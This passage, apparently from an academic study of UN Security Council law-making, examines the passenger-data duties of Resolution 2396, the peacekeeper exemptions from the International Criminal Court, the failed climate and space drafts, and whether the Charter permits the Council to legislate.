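Egypt, the main critic, objected that paragraphs 12 and 15 imposed "new and costly obligations on all States". It had tried to make these obligations depend on the money available to poor countries, but the final text only calls on others to provide help. Uruguay added that some countries might not receive that help because they did not count as priority countries.

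Neither country questioned the Council's right to impose the duties, although Egypt had denied in 2004 that the Council had any legislative authority. According to the record, Egypt wanted stronger language in paragraph 3, on warning other countries about the movements of suspected terrorists, because the paragraph was "not sufficiently compulsory". Musmeci mistakenly cites Egypt as also complaining that the paragraph was too prescriptive.

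### From a booking record to an international duty

An airline or travel agent creates a passenger name record when someone books a flight. The record can include contact details, payment method, baggage and travelling companions. EU rules list 19 types of data. Advance passenger information is a shorter set, taken mainly from the passport, that the airline sends to the authorities around check-in or departure.

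*Expanding travel surveillance*, a critical study by the British civil liberties group Statewatch, explains that authorities check passport data against lists of people they already know about, and search booking data for people on no list. They do the latter, for example, by flagging all men aged 18 to 35 who take a particular route, or passengers who chose an oddly long and expensive one.

After September 2001, the United States began to press other governments to collect airline passenger data. In 2006, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, published guidelines on passenger name records so that airlines would not face different demands in every country. States that did not want the data could ignore the guidelines.

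ICAO can also make firmer rules through annexes to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation. An annex contains "recommended practices", which are optional, and "standards", which states must follow unless they notify ICAO that their own rules differ. In June 2017, ICAO added a chapter on passenger data to the annex on border formalities, and later presented this work as a response to Resolution 2178. From October 2017, a standard required states to set up systems for advance passenger information, but no ICAO standard required every state to collect passenger name records.

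Two months later, the Council imposed that duty in paragraph 12 of Resolution 2396. It urged ICAO to establish a standard for the "collection, use, processing and protection" of the records, but did not itself specify which data to collect, how long to keep them or when the system had to be working. The duty was therefore binding on states before the system's technical rules existed.

ICAO took two and a half years to write those rules. In January 2019 one of its committees agreed to set up a working group, a decision ICAO traces directly to the resolution. A task force met twice that year. On 23 June 2020 ICAO's governing council, which then had 36 members, adopted *Amendment 28 to the International Standards and Recommended Practices* (2020).

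In a letter that July, ICAO (2020) told the other states that the amendment would take effect on 30 October, without a vote by them, unless a majority registered disapproval before then. It became applicable on 28 February 2021. The standards include protections that the Security Council had not spelled out, such as a ban on taking serious action against a passenger solely because of automated processing.

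States can notify ICAO of a difference from the new standards, but doing so does not exempt them from Resolution 2396. A country that tells ICAO it has no system for passenger name records has followed the Chicago Convention's procedure but is still failing to carry out a Council order. If it builds a system that departs from ICAO's technical rules, however, it may well satisfy the Council, which required only a capability "in furtherance of" those rules.

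**National systems.** To comply, a government needs a law requiring airlines to hand over the data, a technical connection to the airlines, and an office, usually called a passenger information unit, to receive and analyse the data. The unit passes suspicious cases to the police, customs or border guards. Since 2019 a UN programme has offered governments software for this work.

The duty has also changed how some countries make their laws. According to Statewatch, the parliamentary assembly of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe found that some governments set up their systems by executive decree while a bill was still pending or delayed in parliament. The duty was binding but had no deadline, so it did not require governments to act that quickly.

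The cost that worried Egypt is still a concern. In *Leveraging the Assistance for Various Passenger Data Exchange Systems*, a paper presented to ICAO for 54 African states, the African Civil Aviation Commission (AFCAC) asks for a global framework of assistance. Bielby (2026), in *Aviation industry urges implementation of API and PNR systems across Africa*, reports that three airline associations were still pressing African governments in August 2026 to set up passenger data systems that follow ICAO's standards. According to IT-Online, the associations want governments to pay because charging airlines or passengers would make flying more expensive.

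No public count tracks compliance year by year, and the available figures measure different things. In 2015, before the order, CTED found 51 states using advance passenger information, according to Biometric Update's *UN calls for expanded use of advance passenger information*. Only 12 of them had interactive systems, which screen each passenger at check-in and can stop someone from boarding. In 2019 the UN's sanctions monitors described 65 states as "generally compliant" on both kinds of passenger data. According to Statewatch, around 60 states had systems for both in use in 2024.

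Seven years after the Council's order, just under a third of UN members had both systems. The slightly lower figure for 2024 does not show that states were giving up, since the monitors may have counted countries whose systems were not yet running, but it does not suggest rapid progress either. The states with working systems include the United States and most of the EU, so they probably handle much more than a third of the world's air passengers.

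It is harder to establish whether the systems catch terrorists. In a 2025 alert, the United Nations described them as a positive outcome of the two resolutions and reported that information-sharing had helped to stop fighters returning from Syria and Iraq. It also warned that terrorist organisations had adapted by using counterfeit documents and looking for other means of transport. Governments are now applying the same idea to ships by amending a maritime convention, although Resolution 2396 covers passenger data only for air travel.

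### European courts and passenger records

The EU adopted its own law on passenger name records in 2016, so most of its members were already building systems when the Security Council ordered states to do so. EU members also had the strictest courts. In July 2017, five months before the Security Council's vote, the EU's Court of Justice found that a draft agreement to send passenger records to Canada was incompatible with fundamental rights.

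In 2022 the court upheld the EU's law but narrowed it considerably. The law had let governments keep every passenger's data for five years, but after six months they may now keep only the records of people whom objective evidence connects with terrorism or serious crime. They may collect data on all flights within the EU only while they face a genuine terrorist threat. The court also ruled out self-learning software that changes its own screening criteria without human review.

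Governments can probably obey these limits and still carry out Resolution 2396, which requires full respect for human rights and does not oblige states to keep anyone's data for any particular period. If the two did conflict, Article 103 of the Charter would give the resolution priority over the EU treaties. According to Statewatch, most EU members have not made the changes that the 2022 judgment requires. heise online's *Council agrees* reports that a court in Wiesbaden, applying the judgment, found the German federal police's processing of the records unlawful.

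The EU has extended the system. Under *Regulation (EU) 2025/13* (2025), passenger information units are to receive passport data along with booking records so that they can process the two together.

Sending data abroad caused a separate dispute, this time with ICAO. One of the 2020 standards limits a state's freedom to block transfers to countries whose systems meet ICAO's rules. EU governments decided to notify ICAO that their rules differ from this standard. In a statement to the Council of the European Union, Germany insisted that ICAO's standards must not stop EU governments from making transfers depend on EU data-protection rules. The notification did not breach Resolution 2396, in which the Security Council only encouraged states to share these records with each other.

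### Objections to punishing journeys and screening travellers

Resolution 2178 requires states to make it a crime to travel abroad for terrorist purposes, so people can be punished for a journey, often before they have hurt anyone. Prosecutors must prove what a traveller intended to do in a place where they usually cannot investigate, so they may have to rely on the traveller's messages, contacts and opinions. States had not agreed on a definition of terrorism, so the same journey could be a crime in one country and not in another. For example, Turkey regarded the main Kurdish militia in Syria as terrorists, while the United States was arming it against ISIL. A foreign volunteer who joined that militia could therefore count as a terrorist fighter to one government and an ally to the other.

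Martin Scheinin, the former special rapporteur, called the resolution a "huge backlash" in the UN's work on terrorism. He pointed out that its duties applied equally to states with "notoriously wide, vague or abusive definitions" of terrorism. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic also warned that the resolution could be abused.

The Council did pay more attention to rights than it had in 2001. In paragraph 5 of Resolution 2178, it told states to comply with human rights, refugee and humanitarian law when acting against recruiters. It attached no such condition to the criminal offences in paragraph 6 or the entry ban in paragraph 8, where abuse seems more likely. However, the preamble contains the Council's usual reminder to comply with international law.

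Each of the four new duties in Resolution 2396 carries its own legal limit, but the resolution omits some practical protections. Paragraph 13, on watch lists, sets no standard of evidence for adding a name and no procedure for removing one. States are to let customs officers, soldiers and intelligence agencies use the lists, and the Council encourages them to share names with other countries. Someone listed for political reasons by one government could therefore have trouble at a foreign airport without learning why. Paragraph 15 does not specify whose fingerprints or facial images a state should collect, or how long it may keep them.

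Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the special rapporteur, warned in 2018 that governments could use these powers to target people who disagree with them "in new and highly coercive ways". Her fear is reasonable because the Council gave the same order to every government, including those that jail their critics as terrorists. The resolutions' references to human rights law offer little protection where no independent court will apply that law.

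Statewatch objects that the screening treats every passenger as a potential suspect, even when democracies carry it out. Statewatch also argues that interactive systems let a country turn people away before they leave home. A refugee whom an airline refuses to carry never reaches the border where they could ask for asylum, and would have to challenge the decision from abroad under a foreign legal system.

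### Did states accept the Council as a legislator?

Musmeci argues that states' response to these resolutions supports reading the Charter to allow the Council to make general rules against terrorism. States sponsored the resolutions in large numbers, praised them as necessary and stopped questioning the Council's powers, which Musmeci treats as subsequent practice. The argument does not extend to other subjects, because many governments objected when the Council legislated on weapons in 2004.

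In March 2019, the Council adopted Resolution 2462, which again ordered all states to criminalise terrorist financing. It had 69 sponsors and passed unanimously. The resolution repeats and extends an old duty, and it belongs with the other legislative resolutions if that counts as legislating. It was also the first such resolution to urge states to consider how their measures might affect impartial humanitarian work.

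Musmeci treats the poor implementation of these resolutions as the main sign of protest against their level of detail. This is less convincing, because Musmeci also explains that many states lack the money or expertise to comply. A government's failure to set up the required computer system is therefore weak evidence of its views on Article 41.

Wang sees little Council legislation in the past decade and attributes this restraint to the lessons of Resolution 1540. But the restraint is hard to see in Resolution 2396, which obliged states to analyse airline bookings, a new duty that Resolution 1373 did not contain.

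Governments may also have kept quiet because they were alarmed and the subject was terrorism. Alarm fits 2014 well, when ISIL was gaining ground and thousands of people were leaving to join it. It fits 2017 less well, since the American representative told the Council that ISIL was "on the run", though returning fighters had by then carried out attacks in several countries. Self-interest may explain as much of the silence as alarm does. Musmeci suggests that some governments welcomed the broad wording because they could use it against opponents at home, and countries that already had passenger-data systems gained from having others build them.

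In the most candid explanation of a vote, Egypt told the Council that it had not wanted to abstain or vote against a counter-terrorism resolution, despite its misgivings about the details. This explains why Egypt supported duties it considered too expensive, but it is weak evidence that Egypt had changed its mind about the Council's power to impose them.

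## Resolutions that lapsed or were vetoed: peacekeepers, climate and weapons in space

The Council passed its lasting rules on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction with all fifteen votes. Attempts at general resolutions on other subjects have failed. In 2002 the Council exempted some peacekeepers from the International Criminal Court, but within two years the United States could no longer get enough votes to renew the exemption. Russia vetoed a draft on climate change in 2021 and a draft on weapons in space in 2024, and a Russian draft on space then fell two votes short. Only the peacekeeping resolutions imposed a duty on states. Governments blocked the climate and space drafts even though these consisted of non-binding requests and appeals.

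| Text | Date of vote | For–against–abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1422, peacekeepers | 12 July 2002 | 15–0–0 | Adopted for twelve months |
| Resolution 1487, peacekeepers | 12 June 2003 | 12–0–3 | Renewed for twelve months |
| Draft S/2021/990, climate and security | 13 December 2021 | 12–2–1 | Vetoed by Russia |
| Draft S/2024/302, weapons of mass destruction in space | 24 April 2024 | 13–1–1 | Vetoed by Russia |
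| Draft S/2024/383, all weapons in space | 20 May 2024 | 7–7–1 | Too few votes |

### Peacekeepers and the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes when national courts cannot or will not do so. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, entered into force on 1 July 2002. The Court can also try citizens of non-member countries for crimes committed on a member's territory. The United States had not joined and did not accept that the Court could try its soldiers.

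On 19 June 2002 the United States proposed a Chapter VII resolution that would have barred every country except a peacekeeper's own from arresting or prosecuting them for anything they did in an operation the Council had set up or authorised. The draft, which appears in the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Compilation of Documents on UN Security Council Resolutions 1422 / 1487* (2004), set no end date for this immunity, so it would have met every criterion for a legislative resolution. All the other Council members reportedly opposed it.

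The United States could put pressure on them because the Council has to renew peacekeeping missions regularly and any permanent member can veto a renewal. In May it had threatened the mission in East Timor but then given way. On 30 June it vetoed the renewal of the mission in Bosnia, which monitored and advised the local police. A UN press release records 13 votes in favour, with Bulgaria abstaining. The French ambassador said that the United States could simply have withdrawn its 46 police officers from the mission. He added that the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia already had jurisdiction in Bosnia and had never caused the Americans any problems. The United States also suggested that it might stop paying its 25 per cent share of the UN's peacekeeping budget. The other members kept the Bosnia mission going with two short extensions while they looked for a compromise.

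The compromise replaced immunity with postponement. Under Article 16 of the Rome Statute, the Court must hold off on a case for twelve months if the Council asks it to in a Chapter VII resolution. The Council can renew the request, but a permanent member that wants the case to go ahead can veto the renewal. In a draft of 3 July, the United States tried to reverse this by making the request renew automatically every year unless the Council decided otherwise. The United States could then have used its veto to keep the exemption indefinitely, the same "reverse veto" that makes Resolution 1373 so hard to repeal.

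Secretary-General Kofi Annan wrote to the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, that day. He objected that the proposal would force states that had ratified the Rome Statute to accept a resolution that "literally amends the treaty". He also thought the problem highly improbable, since no UN peacekeeper had ever come near committing such crimes.

The Council held an open debate on 10 July at Canada's request. Canada's ambassador, Paul Heinbecker, told the Council that it had no power to rewrite treaties, according to UN News' *Security Council debates link between UN peacekeeping, International Criminal Court*. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, replied that Article 16 allowed such a renewable request. But his government dropped the automatic renewal that day and settled for a statement that the Council intended to renew the request each July.

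On 12 July the ambassadors of Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa, none of which then sat on the Council, sent its president a letter of protest. They challenged the Council's right to interpret treaties and change their meaning, but mostly argued that some war crimes might go unpunished. A peacekeeper from a country that had not joined the Court might commit a war crime and later turn up in a country whose own courts could not try foreigners for crimes committed abroad. The Council would be telling that country not to hand the suspect over to the Court, so only the suspect's own government could prosecute. The ambassadors also expected annual renewals to obstruct the Court permanently.

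The Council adopted Resolution 1422 the same day. According to the Coalition for the International Criminal Court, a network that campaigns for the Court, Mexico and Ireland were the last members to give in to American and British pressure. The resolution "requests" the Court to hold off for twelve months and "decides" that UN members shall take no action inconsistent with the request "and with their international obligations". The last phrase was new, and states that had joined the Court could cite it if the resolution ever conflicted with the Rome Statute.

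The resolution's legal basis was weak. The Council cited Chapter VII without finding any threat to the peace, determining only that peace operations serve international peace and that it should make it easier for states to contribute to them. Switzerland had asked how the Court could possibly endanger international peace. The UN's legal counsel reportedly told members that the request would be consistent with Article 16 in this case, but gave no opinion on whether they had invoked Chapter VII properly.

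### Falling support and the abandoned renewal

In June 2003 the United States proposed the same text for another year. France and Syria, which had voted for it in 2002, abstained, as did Germany, which had since joined the Council. According to the *Repertoire of the Practice of the Security Council*, the UN's official summary of the Council's work, the American representative argued that international law binds a state only with its consent, and that the Council respected this principle by exempting the personnel of countries outside the Court. This was an odd principle to cite in support of a Chapter VII resolution that prohibited certain actions by every UN member.

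Annan accepted a second year because the Court was still new and had no cases, but hoped that renewal would not become "an annual routine". Liechtenstein thought the resolution did more damage to the Council than to the Court. It warned that if a case arose, the Court might have to rule on whether the Council had acted legally. Later that month the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe said Resolution 1422 exceeded the Security Council's powers because there had been no threat to the peace.

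The United States asked the Council to extend the exemption for a third year in 2004. By then the press had published photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and Annan urged the Council to refuse. The United States could not find nine votes and withdrew its draft on 23 June, a week before the exemption expired.

Because the exemption lasted only twelve months, its opponents could end it by withholding their votes for renewal, whereas ending a permanent exemption would have required American consent. The United States had more success with exemptions for particular operations. The Council included them, without end dates, in its resolutions on Liberia in 2003 and Darfur in 2005.

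### The climate draft of 2021

The Council has debated climate change since 2007 and has mentioned its effects in texts on Somalia, Mali, the Lake Chad Basin and other places. In 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed what would have been its first resolution on climate and security in general. They started from a 2020 German draft that never reached a vote because China, Russia and the United States resisted it, according to Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021). The United States came to support the idea under President Joe Biden.

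The draft before the UN Security Council (2021) dealt mainly with the UN's own work. The Secretary-General was to report within two years on how climate change affected security in the countries on the Council's agenda, and to take climate risks into account in plans for preventing conflict. Peace missions were also to consider these risks and have staff with suitable training. The draft only encouraged states to consider climate risks in their programmes in affected countries, and urged them to train the people involved. It did not call on any government to reduce its emissions.

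In the preamble, the sponsors described the effects of climate change as potentially "posing a key risk to global peace, security, and stability". This is weaker than a finding that a threat to the peace exists, and the draft does not mention Chapter VII. The UN's press release on the vote wrongly describes the Council as acting under Chapter VII. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI regarded the draft as mainly symbolic and compared it with Resolution 1325, which had put women, peace and security on the Council's agenda in 2000.

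The draft had 113 co-sponsors. On 13 December, twelve members voted for it, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. During the negotiations, these three had sent the other members nearly identical letters. They argued that there was no clear scientific basis for equating climate change with security concerns, and that the right forum was the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, where 197 parties negotiate. They considered it unfair for a few states on the Council to impose their position on everyone else.

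Their reasons differed more at the meeting itself, which the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* summarises:

- Russia said that the draft would distract attention from the deeper causes of conflict in particular countries. Its deputy ambassador had earlier called it potentially "very dangerous" to bring climate to the Council and try to use Chapter VII.
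- India objected that the Council neither works by consensus nor reflects the interests of developing countries. It wanted rich countries to provide $1 trillion in climate finance.
- China accepted that climate change could affect peace but called the connection complex. It preferred to deal with climate in resolutions on particular countries, and worried that rich countries would use the draft as an excuse to neglect their existing commitments.

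In *Action on Draft resolution on Security in the Context of Climate Change*, India's ambassador, Tirumurti (2021), suggested that the sponsors were trying to evade responsibility in the proper forum. This was a hard charge to bring against Niger, a poor Sahel country that described climate change as a danger it already faced. But Kenya, which voted for the draft, made a similar complaint about some of the draft's other supporters, recalling that they had backed a retreat from rich countries' commitments at the Glasgow climate talks a month earlier.

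Russia also pointed out that 80 UN members had not co-sponsored the draft. That is poor evidence of opposition, since France, Kenya and Vietnam all voted for it without co-sponsoring it. According to Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, France feared that a Russian veto would set back the Council's discussions of the subject.

Russia was willing to mention climate change in a text on the Sahel, where the Council was already dealing with several conflicts. It objected to a general statement because climate change affects everyone. The Wire reported that Russia feared others could then use climate as a pretext for putting any country on the Council's agenda.

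The draft authorized nothing beyond writing reports and training staff. But, as Hurd's account of threats to the peace suggests, treating climate change as a security matter could have made binding measures easier to adopt later. A government that wanted to keep the Council out of climate policy therefore had some reason to oppose even a symbolic text.

### Two drafts on weapons in space

In February 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites, which President Vladimir Putin denied. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans its parties from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and all five permanent members have joined it. In March the United States and Japan proposed a resolution to reaffirm this ban. According to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Rejects Second Russian Space Resolution*, they hoped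 to discourage the Russian programme.

Their final text, published as S/2024/302 (UN Security Council, 2024), went slightly further than the treaty. Paragraph 4 affirmed that the treaty's parties must obey it. Paragraph 6 called on all UN members not to develop weapons of mass destruction specifically designed for use in orbit. The treaty bans placing such weapons there but does not mention developing them, and it binds only its parties. Like the climate draft, the text did not cite Chapter VII.

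China and Russia wanted the draft resolution on weapons in space to cover every kind of weapon. In the UN Security Council's *Amendment to the draft resolution contained in document S/2024/302* (2024), they proposed that states take urgent measures to keep all weapons out of space "for all time" and negotiate a binding agreement. They took this wording from a General Assembly resolution that more than 120 states had supported. On 24 April the Council split seven to seven on the amendment, with Switzerland abstaining. Russia then vetoed the draft resolution, which had thirteen votes in favour, while China abstained.

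At the UN Security Council's *9616th meeting* (2024), the Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, made two objections that are hard to reconcile. Before the vote, he said the draft was pointless because the ban had been in force for 57 years. Afterwards, he said the sponsors were using the Council to introduce restrictions not found anywhere else, including in the Outer Space Treaty. The first is a fair objection to paragraph 4, and the second to paragraph 6. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, asked why a country that was following the rules would not support a text reaffirming them. Nebenzia replied that her government had proposed the text only to vilify Russia.

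Russia put its own draft, S/2024/383, to a vote on 20 May. France counted fifteen paragraphs taken directly from the American and Japanese text. Russia had added the failed amendment and a call to conclude a treaty as soon as possible (UN Security Council, 2024). It had also kept the appeal not to develop weapons of mass destruction for use in orbit, apparently the same new restriction that Nebenzia had condemned in April. Japan said it was pleased that Russia was now willing to commit to that principle.

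The members divided as they had on the amendment. Algeria, China, Ecuador, Guyana, Mozambique, Russia and Sierra Leone voted for the draft. France, Japan, Malta, Slovenia, South Korea, Britain and the United States voted against it, and Switzerland abstained. The draft was two votes short, so the three Western permanent members did not need their vetoes. The five elected members that voted for Russia's draft had also voted for the American and Japanese one, so they had accepted every restriction proposed.

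In the UN Security Council's *9630th meeting* (2024), several opponents gave technical reasons. South Korea explained that many space systems have both civilian and military uses, which makes a space weapon hard to define and a ban hard to verify. For example, a spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it could also disable it. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on Draft Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction in Outer Space* (2024), the United States had argued in 2018 that inspecting objects in orbit was not feasible. These are serious problems for a treaty but weaker reasons for refusing to negotiate one, and the Russian draft asked for a treaty that was "reliably verifiable".

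### Was the Council the right place for arms control?

In April Nebenzia told the Council that it was "not the place" to create new restrictions on outer space. He said all UN members should be involved in such decisions, or the Council would be imposing its opinion on everyone else. China agreed that all 193 members had an interest and should take part as equals. It preferred the General Assembly's disarmament committee and the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body of 65 states in Geneva.

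After Russia brought its own draft to the Council, the Japanese ambassador quoted the Russian ambassador, Nebenzia, back to him. Malta complained that Russia had vetoed one text on the grounds that the Council should not discuss space, and then proposed its own. Nebenzia answered that Japan and the United States had put the subject on the agenda, and that Western governments had suddenly discovered the importance of the disarmament forums.

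He had a point, but the Western position was more consistent than his. In April, Britain had said that the debate on further measures belonged elsewhere, and Japan had said that the Council should support the other forums without getting ahead of them. On this view, the Council can reinforce a rule that states have already agreed on but should not choose between rival proposals for a new one. Paragraph 6 of the American and Japanese draft was not quite consistent with this view. Switzerland, Malta and South Korea saw a larger role for the Council, and South Korea wanted it to do more about cyberspace and AI as well as space.

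The Conference on Disarmament, the forum that China preferred, has produced no treaty on space weapons since the General Assembly asked it to work on them in 1981. A committee there discussed them from 1985 to 1994, and China and Russia submitted a draft treaty in 2008. The Conference decides by consensus, so each of its 65 members can veto a decision, a power that only five states have in the Security Council. Sending a subject there protects the equality of states, but it also lets a major power block any new rule.

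The American and Japanese sponsors next went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions on such subjects are not binding. In October 2024 they and more than forty other governments submitted a draft, *Weapons of mass destruction in outer space* (2024), which the Assembly adopted that December.

### What the successful resolutions had in common

Three differences could explain why some resolutions passed and others failed: whether the text restricted a permanent member's own conduct, whether it targeted private people whom all governments opposed, and whether a treaty already covered the subject.

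| Text | Effect on permanent members' own conduct | Target | Existing treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 | Small | Terrorists | Financing convention, not yet in force |
| Resolution 1540 | Small; exempts official weapons programmes | Private buyers and sellers | Three treaties, mainly about states |
| Resolutions 2178 and 2396 | Small | Foreign fighters | None dedicated to them in 2014 |
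| Resolutions 1422 and 1487 | Protected American personnel | The Court's jurisdiction | Rome Statute |
| Climate draft | None directly | None | Climate convention |
| American and Japanese space draft | Restricted Russia's alleged programme | States | Outer Space Treaty |
| Russian space draft | Restricted American military options | States | None banning conventional weapons in orbit |

The effect on permanent members seems to matter most. They bound themselves along with every other state in the resolutions on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, but mostly to things they already did or wanted to do. Each space draft, by contrast, concerned something a permanent member was allegedly building or wanted to remain free to build. The climate draft fits this pattern less well, because Russia objected to what it might lead to rather than to anything it required.

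The United States wanted the peacekeeping exemption as relief from other countries' rules, and the burden fell on members of the International Criminal Court. It could get its way once by threatening to veto missions that other Council members valued. But a veto can only block resolutions, and renewing the exemption took nine votes every year.

Council members agree more easily on action against non-state groups such as terrorists or smugglers, because no government on the Council speaks for these groups and members can vote against them without accusing each other. In the climate and space debates, members had no such common target and quickly began arguing about which governments were to blame.

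An existing treaty gives opponents of a resolution a good argument, but does not seem to decide the outcome. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 passed despite overlapping with treaties, though those treaties were not yet in force or mostly did not cover private conduct. The Russian space draft failed even though no treaty bans conventional weapons in orbit.

These comparisons rest on very few cases, and the successful resolutions had all three advantages, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. Timing may also matter, since relations among the permanent members were worse in 2021 and 2024 than in 2001. Wang argues that changes in world politics have made any expansion of the Council's law-making impossible. That is too strong, because Russia voted for Resolution 2396 more than three years after annexing Crimea, and all fifteen members still agreed to renew CTED's mandate in 2025.

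The votes on space are also weak evidence of what the members might accept if they were trying to agree. A few days before the vote on the Russian draft, Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution on the Prevention of an Arms Race* (2024) described the draft's adoption as unlikely, because members had rejected its most disputed paragraph in April. Russia had held one round of negotiations on the draft. Ecuador, which voted for it, asked why the Council should go through a useless process whose outcome everyone knew.

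## Whether the Charter lets the Council legislate

The UN Charter does not mention legislation by the Security Council. When Iran, Egypt and Indonesia denied in 2004 that the Council had this power, they relied partly on that silence. Lawyers who defend Resolutions 1373 and 1540 rely on the broad wording of the Council's emergency powers. Their argument works only if three propositions are true:

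- A general danger, such as terrorism, can be a "threat to the peace" under Article 39.
- General rules for every state can be "measures" under Article 41.
- States agreed to obey such rules when they joined the UN.

If one of these is false, the Council acted beyond its legal powers (ultra vires). Even then, it would be unclear whether states could ignore the resolutions, since no court has clear authority to annul them.

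### Can a general danger be a threat to the peace?

In October 2001 Costa Rica told the General Assembly that the Council had for the first time declared a phenomenon, international terrorism, to be a threat to the peace in all circumstances. Musmeci notes that until that September the Council had called terrorism a threat to the peace only in connection with particular situations, such as Taliban rule in Afghanistan.

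The lawyer Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that the Council's role is "essentially reactive", so that it can respond to a crisis but cannot regulate future conduct. The Charter's wording gives him some support. Under Article 39 the Council determines "the existence" of a threat, which suggests something already happening. Under Article 40 it can address provisional measures to "the parties concerned", and a general danger has no such parties. Pakistan made a related objection in 2004, telling the Council that the danger of terrorists obtaining weapons of mass destruction was not imminent.

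Eric Rosand, a State Department official, replied in 2004 that the Charter does not restrict the Council to specific situations. Article 39 covers "any threat to the peace". Talmon adds that the UN's purposes include preventing threats as well as removing them, so the Council must be able to act before a danger becomes a particular crisis. This describes the UN's purposes well, but it does not quite settle what Article 39 means, because the Council can use Chapter VII only once a threat exists. The attacks of September 2001 met that condition for Resolution 1373. The Council had less evidence of an existing threat when it adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, though the Khan network had shown that the private trade in nuclear technology was real.

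Talmon concludes that UN members now accept some dangers as threats in themselves, relying mainly on what states have said since the Cold War. In January 1992, when the Council first met at the level of heads of state and government, its president declared on behalf of the members that instability in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields had become a threat to peace and security. The statement also described the proliferation of all weapons of mass destruction as a threat, twelve years before Resolution 1540. The General Assembly has used similar language about mercenaries and the violent break-up of states. These declarations are weaker evidence than a finding under Chapter VII, since governments could agree to them without taking on any duties.

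The Council has treated disease inconsistently. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to the peace, but in 2020 it described COVID-19, a more general danger, only as "likely to endanger" peace. Musmeci points out that this wording comes from Chapter VI, which deals with peaceful settlement. The Council probably chose the weaker phrase for political reasons, because the United States and China were quarrelling over the pandemic at the time, so we can infer little from it about the members' legal views.

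Talmon thinks states may one day regard certain environmental damage, widespread piracy, global pandemics and mass refugee flows as general threats to the peace. He requires a reasonable connection between the danger and the use of force. Without that connection, Article 39 would cover almost any serious problem. With it, his reading of Article 39 is better than Happold's, which adds a restriction the drafters could easily have written but did not.

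### Can a general rule be a "measure"?

Resolution 1373 cites Chapter VII without naming an article. Colombia, then a Council member, identified Article 41 as the resolution's legal basis, and no other article in the chapter fits.

Critics reply that the examples in Article 41 all put pressure on a target. A trade embargo or a break in diplomatic relations ends when the target gives way. A duty to make terrorist financing a crime has no particular target and no obvious end. The Italian lawyer Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz wrote in 2000 that the Council could override states' rights when peace enforcement required it, but that this power did not extend to "law-making" or "law determining". A year earlier the Austrian lawyer Karl Zemanek had argued that the Council could not impose abstract rules of conduct that last indefinitely. Both objected before the Council adopted Resolution 1373. Musmeci, who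 quotes them, agrees that the Council's powers under Chapter VII are for specific situations.

Talmon reads "measures" as broad enough to include general obligations, and the list in Article 41 as only illustrative. He also argues that if the Council can order states to freeze the money of each person behind a particular attack, it can order them to freeze the money of everyone who commits such attacks.

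This second argument is weak because deciding cases and making rules are often tasks for different bodies, and the dispute is about whether the Charter separates them. A judge's power to jail a thief, for example, does not include the power to write the law on theft. The two orders also differ in practice, since the Council's members decide who counts as a terrorist when the Council names the targets, while every government decides for itself under Resolution 1373.

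A better argument starts from Article 39. If terrorism as such can be a threat to the peace, a measure aimed at a single country will not remove it. The Council's power to identify a general threat would be of little use if it could never order a general response. But it could still recommend a treaty or impose sanctions case by case, so this argument makes Talmon's reading of Article 41 sensible but not necessary.

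### What did states agree to when they joined?

Article 25, in which members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, is the usual answer to the complaint that the Council binds states without their consent. Talmon argues that every binding decision rests on this promise, which members made when they accepted the Charter. He treats resolutions as secondary treaty law, which gets its force from the Charter much as a minister's regulation does from a statute.

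This also answers an objection about the sources of international law. Article 38 of the International Court of Justice's statute lists the kinds of law that the Court applies. The list omits Council resolutions but includes treaties, and the Charter is a treaty. Wang denies that the legislative resolutions are a direct source of law under Article 38 but still considers them binding, so the disagreement has little practical effect.

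A more serious problem with the argument from consent is that it cannot prove that the Council may legislate. Under Article 25, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter", and Talmon accepts that a decision binds only if the Council had the power to make it. Consent therefore shows only that states must obey Council legislation if the Council has the power to enact it.

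Switzerland, East Timor, Montenegro and South Sudan had a clearer choice about joining the UN than earlier members did, because they joined after Resolution 1373 and could see that the Council had begun to legislate.

### What the drafters decided at San Francisco

When fifty states negotiated the Charter at San Francisco in the spring of 1945, the Philippines proposed giving the General Assembly authority to enact binding rules of international law, subject to approval by a majority of the Council. The committee that considered the proposal rejected it by 26 votes to 1. Under Article 13, the Assembly can only start studies and make recommendations to encourage the development of international law.

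Opponents of Council legislation can argue that states that refused this power to a body in which they all sat are unlikely to have given it implicitly to a council of eleven. Musmeci cites Elberling's *The Ultra Vires Character of Legislative Action by the Security Council* (2005) among the works arguing that the Council usurped a role the Charter assigns to the Assembly. Happold similarly treats the Charter as a constitution that gives each UN body its own task. In 2004 Japan gave the Council a milder warning, to be careful not to undermine the stability of the international legal framework.

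The 1945 vote does not settle whether the Council can legislate, because the Philippine proposal would have allowed legislation on any subject, while the power Talmon defends covers only threats to the peace. Article 13 does not give the Assembly the exclusive right to develop law either. The Assembly recommended a treaty on terrorist financing before Resolution 1373 and remained free to recommend others afterwards.

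Other decisions at San Francisco favoured a powerful Council. Some smaller states wanted the Charter to define aggression, but the responsible committee left it entirely to the Council to decide what counted as aggression or a threat to the peace. Several also wanted to make collective action subject to "justice and international law". *The United Nations Security Council and the Emerging Crisis of Legitimacy* notes that in the final text of Article 1 this phrase applies only to the peaceful settlement of disputes, and infers that no such limit applies when the Council deals with threats to the peace. That inference goes a little too far, because Article 24 requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles in all its work on peace and security.

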